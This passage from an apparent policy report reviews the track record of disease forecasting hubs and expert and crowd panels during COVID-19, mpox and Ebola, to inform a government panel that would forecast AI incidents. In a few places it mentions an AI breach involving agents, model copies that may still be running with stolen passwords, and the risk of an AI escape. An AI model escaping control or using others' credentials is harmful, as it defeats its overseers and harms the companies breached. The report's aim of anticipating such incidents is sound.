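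| Weeks ahead | Cases, average | Cases, median | Deaths, average | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The median was never much worse and was sometimes far better. The organisers of a human panel can also ask a member with an extreme estimate to explain it before they combine the answers.

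Each round ends when the forecasts are published and scored. The CDC posted the US COVID-19 ensemble on its website every week, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, cited the European hub in its weekly reports on disease threats. Both hubs scored forecasts against counts from a Johns Hopkins University database, and every team knew in advance that they would.

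The US hub opened in early April 2020, after research groups had begun producing forecasts in March, and added an ensemble for new weekly deaths in June. Kerr and colleagues think the hub could have started sooner with today's shared software.

### Who runs the hubs and who pays

The CDC runs FluSight and, since 2024, the current US COVID-19 hub, which began as a partnership with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. About 30 academic and industry teams contribute to the influenza forecasts (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). The national chart that CDC (2026) published in February shows 33 models, including several from Los Alamos National Laboratory and one from the National Institutes of Health. ECDC funded the European COVID-19 hub and in 2023 launched its successor, RespiCast, which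 covers respiratory diseases in 26 countries. Universities run some of the other hubs, including the US hub on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which a group at Johns Hopkins runs.

The CDC also set up a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and a national network of modelling centres called Insight Net. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* explains that they were a response to the first months of COVID-19, when health departments had little modelling expertise of their own and the partnerships that supplied it were often improvised.

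Nobody seems to have published the annual cost of a hub. The host pays for coordination, but the teams get much of their modelling money elsewhere. The funders that Sherratt and colleagues list include the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, Google, the Wellcome Trust and several European governments. Many contributors are academics, who can publish papers about their models and compare them publicly with others. A government running a confidential panel on AI incidents could offer neither benefit, so it would probably have to pay for work that disease hubs get partly for free.

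### Scores against a simple baseline

The main US evaluations cover forecasts of COVID-19 deaths (Cramer and colleagues), COVID-19 cases (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*) and influenza hospital admissions (*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). All three used the weighted interval score to compare each model's forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, with those of a simple baseline.

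| What the teams forecast | Period | Models that beat the baseline | Rank of the hub's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | April 2020 to October 2021 | 18 of 28 | 1st |
| COVID-19 cases, US states and territories | July 2020 to December 2021 | 7 of 22 | 2nd |
| Influenza admissions, US | 2021–22 season | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| Influenza admissions, US | 2022–23 season | 12 of 18 | 5th |

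An official who relied on one team picked at random would have had a good chance of doing worse than by assuming that next week would look like this week. The ensemble was much safer. For deaths, its relative weighted interval score (WIS) was 0.61, against 0.63 for the best single model. A score of 0.61 means 39% less error than the baseline. The ensemble gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

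The ensemble's 95% ranges for deaths were also well calibrated, containing the true figure 90% of the time. For three of the models, the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast as far as 20 weeks ahead, with roughly three to four times the one-week error. But the baseline's error grew even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with only 11 at one week. A rapid panel would mostly forecast over hours or days, and if little changes in that time, it may add nothing to a forecast of no change.

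The European results are similar. Sherratt and colleagues scored 29 models in 32 countries over the 52 weeks from March 2021. The typical model had a relative WIS of 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline, while the ensemble typically scored 0.71. For deaths, the ensemble was nearly as good at four weeks (0.76) as at one (0.69), but for cases its score worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four.

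In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) combined the European models for five countries into ensembles of different sizes. Performance usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the baseline, and larger ones were more consistent. Neither picking the models with the best recent scores nor mixing different types of model gave a clear advantage. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of people, but if it is, a panel could give a usable answer before most of its members had replied. However, four experts working from the same news report may be less independent than four models.

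More recent evaluations cover winters up to 2024–25. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that 38 models submitted enough influenza forecasts that season for the CDC to score them. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) scores the European ensemble over two winters. Both deal with seasonal illnesses that have years of past data, so COVID-19 is still the better comparison for an unfamiliar emergency.

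### What happened when the trend turned

Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases and found that they were least reliable at the start of each wave. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the states contained the true number of cases less than half the time, even one week ahead. This happened again in later waves, and in December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. Its last set, issued as the Omicron variant spread, had the worst scores of the whole period. In most places, cases fell outside the 95% range at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

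Teams mostly extended the recent trend. They forecast too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling, and they were most likely to forecast an increase when the epidemic had already peaked. Only three of the models allowed for people changing their behaviour in the following weeks.

The baseline always predicted no change, yet it beat most teams during rises and falls because its prediction ranges were wider. Most teams predicted the direction better than the baseline but were much too confident about the size of the change. One team, LNQ, kept its ranges close to the right width. It combined three machine-learning models and chose the weights by hand each week. LNQ stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so it is unknown how well it would have handled either.

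Deaths were easier to forecast, but the pattern was the same. During waves in Florida and North Dakota that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths less than 80% of the time. In Germany and Poland in early 2021, many of 15 models beat the baseline while restrictions were stable, but the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March was hard to predict, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

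The hubs' most important result for early warning is that forecasters with plenty of data can project a trend a few weeks ahead but usually can't say when it will break. The first days of an AI incident may have hardly any stable trend to project. A panel's first ranges should therefore be wide, and officials should distrust narrow ones.

### Human crowds against the models

In two experiments, human forecasters in a hub answered the same questions as the models. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) reports one of them, which ran from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants saw the recent figures on a web page and chose a central estimate and a range for each of the next four weeks. The researchers compared the average answer with the median of about five models from other teams.

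*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise over 13 weeks from May to August 2021. The table gives the error of the crowd's two-week-ahead forecasts relative to the hub's ensemble, which is much harder to beat than the baseline. A value of 1 means the two had the same error.

| Where, and how scored | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
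| Germany and Poland, ordinary scale | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, ordinary scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland, the crowd's forecasts had 11% less error than the models' for cases but 26% more for deaths. People may have been better at forecasting cases because they could use information that was hard to put into a model, such as Germany's partial lockdown from 2 November 2020 and its tighter testing criteria from 11 November. Neither the crowd nor the models foresaw the peak in cases, but the crowd adjusted faster once cases began to fall.

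Models have an advantage in forecasting deaths because deaths follow reported cases after a fairly predictable delay. Suppose that 2% of people with a reported infection die, on average three weeks later. If a country reports 50,000 cases this week, a model can calculate without human judgment that about 1,000 deaths will follow in three weeks. A realistic model spreads those deaths over several weeks and estimates the percentage from recent data. Bosse and colleagues built a model like this for Germany and Poland. It was slightly more accurate than the crowd on deaths two weeks ahead, but less accurate at three and four weeks, when it had to rely increasingly on another model's forecasts of cases.

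This advantage lasts only while the relationship between cases and deaths is stable. In the UK in the summer of 2021, vaccination and younger patients were changing it. Cases peaked in July, but deaths kept rising slowly, and from mid-August all the forecasts of deaths were too low. The crowd and the models were about equally accurate on deaths in that study. With only 13 weeks of forecasts, the difference from the German and Polish result could also be due to chance.

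The UK results depend on the scoring scale. On the ordinary scale, an error of 50,000 cases counts the same whether the true figure is 60,000 or 300,000, so the weeks around the peak contribute most to the total. On the logarithmic scale, errors count in proportion, so forecasting double the true number counts about the same at any size. The models' forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's. That helped the models on the ordinary scale, because both groups overpredicted cases after the peak, and hurt them on the logarithmic scale, because both had underpredicted cases on the way up. The organisers of a panel should choose the scale before the round, according to which mistake would be worse for officials.

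Some participants in the UK also forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Software then converted their answers into forecasts of cases and deaths. For cases, participants could preview the result, and this method worked about as well as forecasting directly. The death forecasts, which had no preview, had 2.1 times the ensemble's error. If a panel's organisers ask for an input and calculate the final forecast themselves, they should show members what their estimates imply.

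Both crowds were overconfident about cases. In Germany and Poland, the 90% ranges for cases contained the true number 55% of the time at two weeks ahead and 38% of the time at four weeks. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening people's ranges by formula before using them. An organiser would need past forecasts from the same people to know how much to widen their ranges.

Recruitment was the other weakness. The German and Polish study had 32 participants, but a typical forecast came from only six, and the only two people who took part every week were also its authors. The UK tournament, advertised with a public leaderboard, weekly emails and prizes of £100, £50 and £25, attracted 90 participants, with 17 in a typical week, but most people still left after a single forecast. Self-described experts did slightly better than non-experts on cases. On deaths, which group did better depended on the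 scale, and the two groups combined did better than either alone.

COVID-19 had been spreading for at least seven months in all three countries, so neither crowd faced a truly new problem. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Farrow and colleagues, in which people beat computer models on two US influenza seasons but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a virus new to most of the Americas. Human judgment may therefore be less of an advantage in an unfamiliar emergency than the results for COVID-19 cases suggest.

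### Projections for different assumptions

Ordinary forecasts can mislead a government that is about to act because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, forecasters may already have allowed for a measure they expect. An official might take a forecast of falling cases as a reason not to impose a restriction, when the forecasters only predicted the fall because they expected the restriction.

Scenario projections avoid this by stating their assumptions. Since December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has asked teams what would happen under certain conditions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) describe and score its work in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The coordinators talk to health officials and choose two uncertain factors, such as how easily a new variant spreads and how many people get vaccinated. They set a high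 and a low value for each, which makes four scenarios. Four to nine teams then project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, from three months to a year ahead.

The coordinators also combine the teams' answers differently, by averaging the probabilities that teams give to each outcome after dropping the highest and lowest values. If half the teams expect a large wave and half expect none, the combined projection keeps both possibilities, whereas a median of the teams' numbers might show a moderate wave that no team expects.

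The hub ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. It took an average of five weeks to publish projections after settling the scenarios, ranging from two to ten. Omicron emerged while the hub was preparing its tenth round, and the coordinators cancelled the release. The next two rounds covered Omicron directly, with assumptions about how easily it spread and how severe it was. They drew on early data from South Africa, where the variant was already spreading. These rounds were unusually accurate, tracking the wave closely over three months. Their projections of cases and admissions beat the ordinary hub's four-week forecasts, even though those forecasts used newer data.

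Howerton and colleagues are not sure why. The assumptions were good, and people's behaviour was fairly stable over those months. For Delta, the hub also chose a realistic range for how easily the variant spread, but still missed the timing and size of the wave. It did warn officials that cases were likely to rise again.

Scoring projections is difficult because a projection can fail when its assumptions turn out wrong, even if the modelling was sound. Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios closest to what happened, and excluded the period after an unexpected variant had become dominant. On that basis, the ensemble had 46% less error than an assumption of no change for cases, 39% less for admissions and 58% less for deaths. It had more error than the four-week forecasts for all three, and twice as much for deaths. Its 95% ranges contained the true figure about 80% of the time, compared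 with about 40% for the typical team. The ensemble correctly identified only 24% of increases. These scores may overstate the hub's accuracy, since the researchers chose the most realistic scenarios afterwards.

The projections were useful anyway, because officials could compare the results of different decisions. They contributed to the US decisions to offer vaccines to children aged 5 to 11 and to recommend updated boosters widely in September 2022. A government facing an AI incident could ask for the same kind of comparison, perhaps based on two factors: whether the developer has found every running copy of a model, and whether the copies hold working passwords for other companies' systems. The hub's two-week minimum would be far too slow, so the organisers would have to write most of the scenarios beforehand and collect only the estimates on the day.

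### How much of this an AI incident offers

Health departments reported cases and deaths throughout the pandemic, so the hubs' teams could see each week how their last forecast had turned out. In the Hugging Face breach, the public received only a handful of announcements over six weeks, and most of the useful figures were in OpenAI's logs, so a panel would have been estimating from a few paragraphs of text.

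The hubs also asked the same question repeatedly. In the evaluation of US death forecasts, each model could predict about 17,000 outcomes across 55 places, 79 weeks and four horizons, which let researchers tell a good model from a lucky one. If a government asked an AI panel ten questions four times a year, the panel would need more than 400 years to reach that number.

Fast resolution is the third thing AI incidents mostly lack. A hub can score a one-week forecast about a week after it is made, but the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face breach did not come out until 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. Published figures can also change. In August 2022 Johns Hopkins changed its definition of a UK COVID-19 death and revised its past figures to match, so Bosse and colleagues had to use the figures as they stood in 2021. A question for an AI panel should name the source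 and the date on which the organisers will read it.

Governments could create some of these conditions. The reporting rules that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and the system that the US Super Intelligence Force is planning, could produce a regular count of incidents by type and developer. Panel members could forecast that count every week or month, and the organisers could score the forecasts quickly. The count would have the same flaw as COVID-19 case counts, which rose and fell partly with the amount of testing. When several developers search their records at once, as they did this autumn, the number of reported incidents jumps even if no new incidents have occurred.

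Such records might also provide an early figure that a later one follows with a known delay, which is what made deaths easier to forecast than cases. Companies often disclose an incident weeks after they discover it, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal and Google with its break-ins. If a government knew how long developers typically wait and how many cases they had under review, it could use a simple calculation to estimate how many more victims they would name in the following weeks. The panel could then concentrate on questions the calculation can't answer, such as whether a model is still running somewhere.

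## How expert panels have done at short notice

Hubs need data, and in the first days of an emergency there may be none. Several panels have given numerical estimates anyway. Collecting the answers took from five minutes a question to two weeks. Most panels that forecast the size of an outbreak underestimated it at first, and few gave ranges of the right width.

### The US expert surveys of early 2020

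For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling every week from 18 February to 11 May 2020. They had no panel when the virus reached the United States, so they emailed researchers, advertised on an online forum for modellers and vetted the people who came forward. Of the 72 they approached, 41 contributed, with between 15 and 22 taking part in any one week. Each survey had four to seven questions, opened on a Monday and closed the next day. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights, published a summary every week and sent it directly to state and federal health officials.

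In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the panel gave a 66% chance that deaths would pass 100,000 by the end of the year and about a 45% chance that they would pass 250,000. The count on 31 December was 336,802. Later in March, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

The panel's central estimate of deaths was too low in all five surveys that asked for one, but the true figure fell within the panel's range every time. The ranges were very wide, with the one from 16 March starting at 6,000 deaths and the one from 30 March reaching 1.7 million. They were too wide for planning hospital beds, but an official who saw one alongside the model's estimate of 81,000 deaths would have had good reason to doubt the model.

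Over the first four surveys, the panel's weekly median forecasts of reported cases averaged 51% below the numbers that states reported at the end of each week. From the fifth survey on, the average difference was 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average. On 9 March, the researchers had begun sending members feedback on their earlier forecasts, which may have helped. Steadier case counts could also explain part of the improvement.

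The panel's 90% ranges for cases contained the reported number in all 13 weeks, which suggests that they were, if anything, too wide. But its 80% ranges for late March were far too low, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* On 16 and 17 March the panel gave a range of about 7,000 to 24,000 cases for 22 March, but the true number was 33,404. For 29 March its range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the true number, 139,061, was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

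Both results can be true because the forecast averages only 18 members, each with about 5.6% of the weight. A 90% range leaves out the top 5% of the probability, so a single member who expects far more cases than everyone else can stretch it to include the truth. An 80% range leaves out the top 10%, which is more than one member's weight. The panel's good record at 90% may therefore depend on one or two pessimists, who might not answer next time.

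The combined forecast ranked in the top half against individual experts' forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and none of the experts who completed at least ten surveys had a better average rank. Giving more weight to experts who had done well before did not help much, because nobody did well consistently. In the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of weekly cases was worse than an unskilled forecast that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest answers anyone gave.

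The experts did worst at estimating the share of infections that testing had detected, which nobody could observe. From early March to late April, their combined estimate was between 6% and 16%. This matched the computer models of the time, which some members probably relied on. Most models fitted a year later implied far more infections, and some put the share detected in early March as low as 0.1%. A panel that reads the same few analyses as everyone else will repeat their mistakes. In the Hugging Face breach, the early reports of one or two agents could have misled a panel in the same way.

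McAndrew and Reich also asked for forecasts of cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington state three to five weeks later, depending on whether the state relaxed its restrictions. The forecast for the option closer to what the state did was off by between 5% and 23%, and the forecast for the other option by between 54% and 76%. This is encouraging, because officials usually want to know the effect of a decision. However, the test covered only three states, and the researchers judged afterwards which option was closer. Georgia extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk, and Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties, so neither state exactly matched either option.

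### Crowds on platforms that already existed

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites where members forecast public events all year round, so an organiser can put a question to thousands of people without recruiting anyone. For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022), Codi, Luk and colleagues used both sites to run six monthly surveys from January to June 2021. A total of 404 people took part, with about 12 days to answer each survey.

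The crowd forecast one to three weeks ahead for the whole United States. Its average error for deaths was 7%, compared with 10% for the US hub's ensemble, and both had an average error of about 33% for cases. With only six forecasts of each, the difference on deaths may be due to chance. The crowd was much less accurate on the share of infections from variants that could evade immunity, with an average error of 57% that reached 153% in the last survey. Codi and colleagues suggest that people had no signals comparable to the case and hospital counts that help with forecasting deaths.

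These surveys came a year into the pandemic, so the mpox outbreak of 2022 was a better test of speed. Doctors detected mpox, then called monkeypox, in Europe in early May. On 20 May there were only 146 suspected and confirmed cases in countries where the disease is not normally found. Within two weeks of the first reported case in London, researchers had posted questions on Metaculus. *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022* (2022) reports 686 predictions, including revisions, from the first six days.

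| Question | What the crowd expected, 19 to 24 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in Europe by 1 July | 32% chance of 500 to 1,000; 23% chance of 2,000 or more | 5,762, by one forecaster's count |
| US states with a case by 1 July | 20% chance of 20 to 30; 13% chance of 30 or more | At least 27 |
| WHO declares an international emergency in 2022 | About 25% | Declared on 23 July |

In two of these cases the crowd's first answer was more accurate than its later ones. Over the six days, the median forecast for the number of US states fell from 35 to 14, and the probability of a WHO declaration fell from above 80% to about 25%. The first medians came from only a few people, so their accuracy may have been luck. Members could also see the current group forecast before giving their own, which may have pulled their answers towards it.

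The full record covers 1,275 forecasts from 442 people up to the end of July. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, scored them against three simple models, one assuming no change, one a steady trend and one exponential growth. The crowd's combined forecast beat all three from two to eight weeks ahead, but the no-change model did better at one week. Most individual forecasts were too low, and the value each person thought most likely tended to be close to the latest reported number.

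Some of the crowd's success may be an accident of the website's design. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, on which 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. A forecast that looks symmetrical on such a scale has a long tail of high values, and the true figures lay in that tail. The scale may also have kept the forecast ranges wide as the deadline approached. A week before one question closed, the crowd still gave a 10% chance that Canada's total would be 38 or lower, although Canada had already reported 260 cases. McAndrew and colleagues recommend letting forecasters rule out impossible values.

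The organisers had a crowd ready but still had to recruit specialists. They personally emailed experts in disease modelling, and MIDAS's *Collaboration opportunity monkeypox virus forecasting* (2022), a notice on the website of a research network for modellers, asked experts to submit forecasts "as soon as possible". Only one of the experts who received a personal email is known to have taken part. The others may have been too busy with the outbreak. A government that needs specialists in an emergency should probably get their agreement and identify substitutes beforehand.

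The forecasts of WHO's decision are hard to judge. McAndrew and colleagues give a median of about 40% in each of the three weeks before the declaration, but the question's page on Metaculus (2022) shows 60%. The two figures may come from different dates or different ways of combining the answers. Another standing platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had been asking since 2021 whether WHO would declare any new emergency by the end of July 2022. Burton (2022), in *Monkeypox*, reports that its crowd's forecast never rose above 46% and was nearly 30% when last recorded. An official who scores a panel on a question like this needs to fix the date and the method of combining answers in advance.

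### Experts against models during an Ebola epidemic

The 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused more than 3,300 reported cases and 2,100 deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts made in the epidemic's last months by people who knew the response well with those of two computer models. The forecasts were meant to identify new places the outbreak might soon reach, partly to choose sites for a vaccine trial.

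The researchers recruited 15 experts, most of them from WHO and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and held 40 interviews, mostly over WhatsApp. In about half of the interviews, the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks. Each expert estimated how many cases a district (a "health zone") would report in the next month by placing 20 chips, each worth 5%, in on-screen boxes marked 0–1 cases, 2–4 cases and so on. The experts could also name other districts they were worried about. The researchers then used the Brier score to assess the probabilities that cases would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20.

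Overall, the experts' average forecast did about as well as the models. The models were better at predicting whether a district would have at least two cases, and slightly better at ranking districts by risk. In March 2020, when no district had any cases, the experts did much better because they broadly expected the outbreak to be over. No individual expert beat the group average over the whole study.

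The experts tended to overestimate the chance of small outbreaks and underestimate the chance of large ones. They gave the district of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, and it had none. In January they gave Beni a 0% chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. With chips worth 5% each, an expert who thinks the chance is 1% has to choose between 0% and 5%, so organisers of a panel on rare events should offer finer steps.

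Agreement among the experts did not reliably predict new outbreaks. In December, seven of the ten experts nominated Oicha as an additional district at risk and five nominated Komanda, but neither reached two cases. The additional districts that did were Butembo and Katwa, which only two experts had named, each with a 50% chance. Even so, the experts' average beat both models every month on districts outside the main list, where the models had little recent data.

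The researchers held interviews up to two weeks before the month they covered, and found it hard to schedule phone calls with people who were running a response. The study also started 15 months into the epidemic, when cases were falling and "nothing will happen" was often the right answer, so it is weak evidence of how experts would do in the first week.

### How wide the ranges should have been

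Recchia and colleagues ran the clearest test of overconfidence in the early pandemic. Between 7 and 12 April 2020, almost all of their 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public answered four questions about the end of the year. The researchers found the experts, who were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist, through social media. Each person gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. In a well-calibrated group, about 75% of the ranges would have contained it.

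| Question, for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that contained the outcome | Public's ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

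The experts were closer than the public on every question, and closer than the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test. But both groups greatly underestimated how many people would die and how many would catch the virus. Only the number of deaths is a direct count. Recchia and colleagues worked out the other three outcomes from later estimates of the fatality rate, so these are less certain. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar result from a UK survey in March 2020, in which health workers predicted better than other people but still inaccurately.

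These experts probably prepared little, and few had any reason to care about their score. Asking for a best estimate first also tends to make ranges narrower, because people adjust outwards from it. A trained panel with regular feedback should do better, but professionals are often overconfident about their own subjects. Recchia and colleagues cite Lin and Bier's review of 27 studies, most of which involved experts working on real problems. In every study, fewer than 90% of the true values fell within the experts' 90% ranges.

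The direction of the error is less predictable. Published forecasts for the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic were mostly too high, and only 37% fell between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths. An organiser who responds to the COVID-19 results by raising every estimate would probably overestimate the next Ebola epidemic. Widening the ranges is safer but makes them less useful.

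Experts can still answer very quickly if someone has assembled them. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2024 workshop where 114 US health officials, epidemiologists and modellers had five minutes to answer each of two questions about the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania. The first was about the share of cases from H3, an influenza strain that often causes worse illness. The group gave a 25% probability to the range that turned out to be right, compared with 6% from a simple computer model. The second was about the peak number of hospital admissions, and the group gave the right range only 5%, compared with the model's 7%. Admissions peaked at 4,318 that winter, while the highest peak in the previous three winters was 1,299.

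### Two British decisions: March and December 2020

During the pandemic, SAGE took much of its modelling advice from SPI-M-O, a group of modellers from several universities that reported to it. In March 2020, one of the main things officials wanted to know was the doubling time, the number of days in which cases double. The group revised its estimate several times. On 10 February, SPI-M-O (2020) estimated three to five days for the Chinese province of Hubei. SPI-M-O's statement of 2 March 2020 gave four to six days for Wuhan, Hubei's capital. By mid-March SAGE was giving estimates for the UK itself, recorded in *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*, *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) and *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020).

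| Date (2020) | Group | Doubling time | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | SPI-M-O | 3 to 5 days | Hubei |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | 4 to 6 days | Wuhan |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5 to 6 days | UK cases |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days | UK cases |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3 to 5 days | UK patients in intensive care |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3 to 4 days | UK patients in intensive care |

The true figure for mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days, according to a modeller's later statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The first range in the table contains that figure, although the range came from another country, while the estimates of 16 and 18 March missed it even though British data were available.

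The difference matters because cases that double every six days increase about fivefold in two weeks, while cases that double every four days increase about elevenfold. On 18 March SAGE thought that London could run out of intensive care beds by early April. Two days later, SPI-M-O said in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that this was very likely to happen by the end of March, even if the government took further measures that day.

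Late data were part of the problem. On 13 March SAGE learned that its modellers' figures were five to seven days old, and concluded that the UK had more cases than SAGE had thought (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). If cases double every four days, a six-day-old count shows only about a third of the current number. On 18 March the hospital data were still too unstable for easy trend analysis.

But at least one member, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, already had a better number. On 17 March he told the journalist Robert Peston that the new baseline estimate was 4.3 days (Peston 2020, *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*). The next day he attended the SAGE meeting that called five to seven days a reasonable assumption. If the minutes had recorded members' separate estimates instead of a consensus, officials would have seen a range that included four days and could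 have asked about it.

It is still unclear when the advisers changed their minds. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that SPI-M saw in mid-March that the doubling time had fallen to three days, and that SAGE then advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. His evidence is difficult to reconcile with the minutes of 18 March. *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023), a critical blog post, quotes it in a dispute over what SAGE knew and when. The government announced a national lockdown on 23 March.

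In December the advice was much faster. NERVTAG, a standing group that advises the government on new respiratory viruses, met on 18 December to discuss a new variant, later called Alpha, and concluded with moderate confidence that it was substantially more transmissible (NERVTAG, 2020). The next day Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a stay-at-home order for London and much of south-east England, which began on 20 December.

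The group was right about Alpha, which became dominant in the UK. It already had evidence to work from, since the health secretary had told Parliament about the variant on 14 December, and by then Britain was sequencing large numbers of virus samples. The government also had a system of regional restrictions to which it could add a stricter level, whereas in March it had neither the data nor the rules.

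Neither panel made a forecast that can be scored, because the advisers attached no probability to the doubling times or to the judgment about Alpha. Both were standing panels with capable members, so having a panel in place doesn't explain why one was late and the other quick.

### Standing panels for volcanoes and earthquakes

Two expert panels on natural hazards were designed to give probabilities repeatedly. One of them deals with the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The volcano began erupting in 1995, and scientists there soon started using formal elicitation to advise the island's government. A committee has since met roughly every six months to a year. Its members give probabilities for events such as a large collapse of the lava dome in the coming months, and the organisers weight each member's estimates by their answers to test questions. Officials have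 used the resulting risk estimates in deciding which parts of the island people may enter.

Because the committee has asked similar questions on a regular schedule, researchers can build up a record and check it, which none of the emergency panels in this section could do for long. The committee is not especially fast, though. Day-to-day warnings on Montserrat come from the local volcano observatory, which watches the instruments continuously. A panel on AI incidents could likewise meet on a schedule to estimate the risk of a serious escape.

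The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council is a closer model for emergencies. This group of earthquake scientists advises the state's emergency agency, which can call it together by telephone. On 24 March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck during a swarm of small earthquakes near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Within hours the council met and estimated a 1% to 5% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more over the next several days. When another swarm began in the same area on 26 September 2016, the state issued an advisory the next day, giving a 0.03% to 1% chance of such an earthquake over the following week. No large earthquake followed in either case.

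The council can answer this quickly because seismologists had already worked out how often small earthquakes near the fault come before large ones. Members mostly have to decide how far the method applies to the current swarm. No such table of past frequencies exists for AI, and compiling one from incident reports would probably speed up a panel more than any software would.

Scoring these estimates is nearly impossible. Suppose the council gave a 1% chance of a large earthquake for each of 20 swarms. If it was right, there would be an 82% probability of no large earthquake. If the true chance was 5% each, the probability would still be 36%, so the council could be wrong by a factor of five without anybody noticing for decades. The top of the 2016 range is also more than 30 times the bottom, although both ends pointed to the same mild precautions.

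### Are standing panels faster or better?

The table lists the panels described in this section. "Existed beforehand" means the group or platform was already in place when the emergency started.

| Panel | Existed beforehand? | Time to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 experts, 2020 | No | 2 days per survey | Cases 51% too low on average in the first four weeks; 90% ranges always contained the outcome |
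| UK COVID-19 experts, April 2020 | No | About 6 days | 75% ranges contained the outcome 36% to 57% of the time |
| Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, 2021 | Yes | About 12 days per survey | About the same as the US hub's ensemble |
| Mpox crowd, 2022 | Platform yes, specialists no | 686 predictions in 6 days | Mostly too low, but better than three simple models from 2 to 8 weeks ahead |
| Ebola experts, 2019–20 | No | Interviews up to 2 weeks ahead of the month | About the same as two models |
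| Health officials on influenza, 2024 | No (workshop audience) | 5 minutes per question | Better than a simple model on one question, slightly worse on the other |
| SPI-M-O and SAGE, March 2020 | Yes | Advice every few days | Doubling time too long until 20 March; no probabilities to score |
| NERVTAG, December 2020 | Yes | One meeting | Correct; no probability to score |
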